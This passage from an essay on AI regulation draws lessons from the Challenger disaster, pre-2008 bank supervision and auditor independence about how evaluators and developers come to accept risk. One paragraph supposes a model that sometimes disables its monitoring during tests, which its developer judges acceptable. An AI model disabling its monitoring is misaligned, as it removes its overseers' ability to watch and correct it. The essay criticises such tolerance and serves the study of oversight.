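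The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying because the forecast was unusually cold. They suspected that cold made the rings slower to seal, but their data were limited and showed no clear pattern. NASA's managers challenged them, and Thiokol's own managers then overruled them. In Vaughan's view, the engineers lost partly because everyone shared a strict idea of what made a good technical argument, and a worry without firm numbers did not qualify. The shared assumptions that let experts work together also made it hard for them to take a warning seriously.

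Not everyone at NASA and Thiokol agreed. Six months before the disaster, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that the joint could cause a catastrophe and loss of life. Some readers therefore blame managers and the pressure to launch on schedule more than Vaughan does. The two explanations are compatible, because schedule pressure makes it tempting to accept a reassuring analysis, and a habit of accepting such analyses makes it easier to give in to the pressure.

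An AI company could make the same mistake by judging each model against the last one. Suppose a model sometimes disables its monitoring in tests but does no serious damage, and the company decides that this is acceptable. If the next model does it slightly more often, that looks like a small change from a level the company has already approved. The European Code partly guards against this. A model can count as "similarly safe or safer" only if its scores on simple capability tests are at most negligibly higher than those of the model it is compared with. But this rule only affects which models can skip part of the process, and a developer can still put a more dangerous model through all of it and find its risk acceptable.

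### British banks before 2008

The Financial Services Authority required firms to have "adequate" risk management systems. Before the financial crisis, its supervisors mostly checked whether large banks had the right structures, procedures and reporting lines. They did not think it was their job to question a bank's business strategy. Adair Turner, who became the Authority's chairman in 2008, blamed this on a belief that markets correct themselves and that a bank's managers understand its risks best. Politicians also pressed the Authority to be less intrusive, because they wanted banks to do business in London (Black).

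Banks and their supervisors could therefore agree that a system was adequate without finding out whether the bank was likely to survive. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, suffered a run in 2007 and needed a government rescue. The Authority was supposed to keep it under "close and continuous" supervision, but in practice monitored it remotely and occasionally. Officials elsewhere in the Authority assumed the bank was getting much more supervision than it was.

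Ford describes a more general danger she calls "creep". If a regulator does not push back, firms will interpret a broad term in their own interest, and competition can move the meaning further in the same direction. She quotes the head of Citigroup in 2007: "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". A bank that had adopted a stricter idea of adequate risk management on its own would have lost business to its rivals.

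American regulators made a similar mistake with a programme that let large investment banks use their own risk models to decide how much capital to hold. Seven officials oversaw five of these firms, and Ford reports that they completed no inspections in the 18 months before one of the firms, Bear Stearns, collapsed. The regulators left the details to the banks because the banks knew more, but did too little to check whether the banks used that knowledge well.

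Broad principles do not always lead to weak supervision. At the time, the same British authority was supervising sales to ordinary customers quite aggressively, using one principle about fairness. Firms proposed to use customer satisfaction surveys to prove that their products were suitable. The Authority refused, because customers who don't understand a complicated product may be satisfied with one that is wrong for them. Black suggests that politics explains much of the difference. Ordinary customers vote, and firms cannot easily serve them from another country, whereas a large bank can threaten to move its trading business abroad. In her view, the Authority's problem was arguably that it was not "principles based" enough in its supervision of banks.

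### The same features in AI

Frontier AI has several of the features that contributed to these failures.

| Feature | Earlier example | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies create the practice that others use to judge them | Employers' complaints procedures | Developers write the frameworks that state laws enforce |
| Companies hold most of the expertise and data | Banks' own risk models | Developers run many of the tests and decide what outsiders see |
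| People accept a risk because nothing terrible has happened yet | Damaged O-rings | Reviewers take some comfort from weeks of public use without a major incident |
| Regulators and companies belong to the same social and professional circles | British banking | Researchers move between developers and evaluators |
| Competition rewards a lenient interpretation | Banks before 2008 | Some developers' commitments depend on what their rivals do |

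The movement of researchers is easy to see because the field is so small. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. These moves are not improper, and frontier models would be hard to evaluate without people who have helped to build them. Ford considers regulators with industry experience irreplaceable. She worries more that they will see problems the way their old colleagues do than that they will do those colleagues favours.

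She also mentions a contrary argument by the law professor Donald Langevoort that light supervision is more likely to succeed in a small, socially connected industry. People who expect to meet again have reputations to protect, and they may notice quickly when a colleague cuts corners. That could work for AI as long as researchers care what their peers at other companies think, but it would work less well if most of them came to regard the same risk as normal.

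The cases also differ in important ways. Boisjoly's warning stayed inside his company until after the disaster, whereas outsiders publicly attacked OpenAI's interpretation of its own framework within days of a model's release. METR also says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. With so much open disagreement, the whole field is unlikely to settle on a complacent interpretation soon, but a developer, its preferred evaluators and a friendly official could more plausibly do so among themselves.

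Hindsight also makes these comparisons look stronger than they are. Vaughan, Ford and Black chose to study failures, and organisations whose experts accepted a small risk and turned out to be right are rarely studied at such length. The cases illustrate how agreement can go wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

### Letting outsiders in

One remedy is to give critics a permanent place in the process. Ford argues that an interpretive community needs enough common ground for its members to talk to each other, but not so much that they can imagine only one answer. She recommends hiring regulators partly for their independence of mind and paying more attention to dissenters when a whole industry seems to be rushing in one direction.

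Critics need information and some power to interrupt, as well as an invitation to meetings. Britain's financial regulator had official panels of consumers and practitioners before the financial crisis, but they did not prevent the failure of Northern Rock. After the crisis, the regulator gave its internal Risk Division some power to interrupt. Important supervisory meetings could not go ahead without a member of the division, who also assessed how well everyone else took part. The regulator also became more willing to challenge banks' choice of leaders. Between October 2008 and January 2010, it interviewed 332 candidates for senior posts and rejected 25 (Black).

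Embedded evaluators could do something similar at AI companies, but only if they can report a serious objection to someone outside. They may come to share the company's assumptions after months of working beside its staff. Replacing them regularly would reduce that danger, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

Published reasons help people who took no part in the discussions. Ford cites a newspaper report that a secret exercise by British officials in 2004 revealed the danger Northern Rock posed, and that the officials concluded they could not force the bank to change. She wonders what would have happened if they had made the results public. Depositors might have panicked, which is a serious objection, but other banks, journalists or members of parliament might also have forced the bank to change three years sooner. AI authorities face a similar choice, because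 a full explanation of why a safeguard is weak could help someone defeat it. They could publish the reasoning and withhold the technical details, or release the details once the developer has fixed the problem.

The best evidence for another remedy, preventing companies from choosing their own auditors, comes from Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly assigned some factories to a different system. Their auditors were chosen at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once,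 so it does not show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factories. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, so rechecking an AI auditor's work would be harder.

Rating agencies before the financial crisis had the incentives that the experiment removed. Ford points out that issuers of mortgage-backed securities paid them handsomely for good ratings. Illinois's law lets a developer hire its own auditor. The state could instead assign auditors from an approved list and collect their fees from developers.

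All these remedies make agreement harder, at least at first. Suppose two experienced reviewers judge the safeguards on 20 models and agree on 18, or 90%. An outsider joins them and agrees with each on only 14, or 70%, so the average agreement between pairs falls to about 77%. The outsider must have contradicted both reviewers on five models. She may have misunderstood those five, or noticed a weakness that the others had learned to ignore.

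The percentages cannot show which explanation is right, so someone has to go back to the five models and examine the evidence. It helps if the outsider writes down her verdicts and reasons before she hears the others', because otherwise she may defer to them. The reviewers should also retest the disputed safeguards where they can. If the outsider was wrong, they can write down why for the next newcomer. If she was right, developers who relied on the old interpretation will need time to adjust, and some may have to withdraw models the reviewers already approved.
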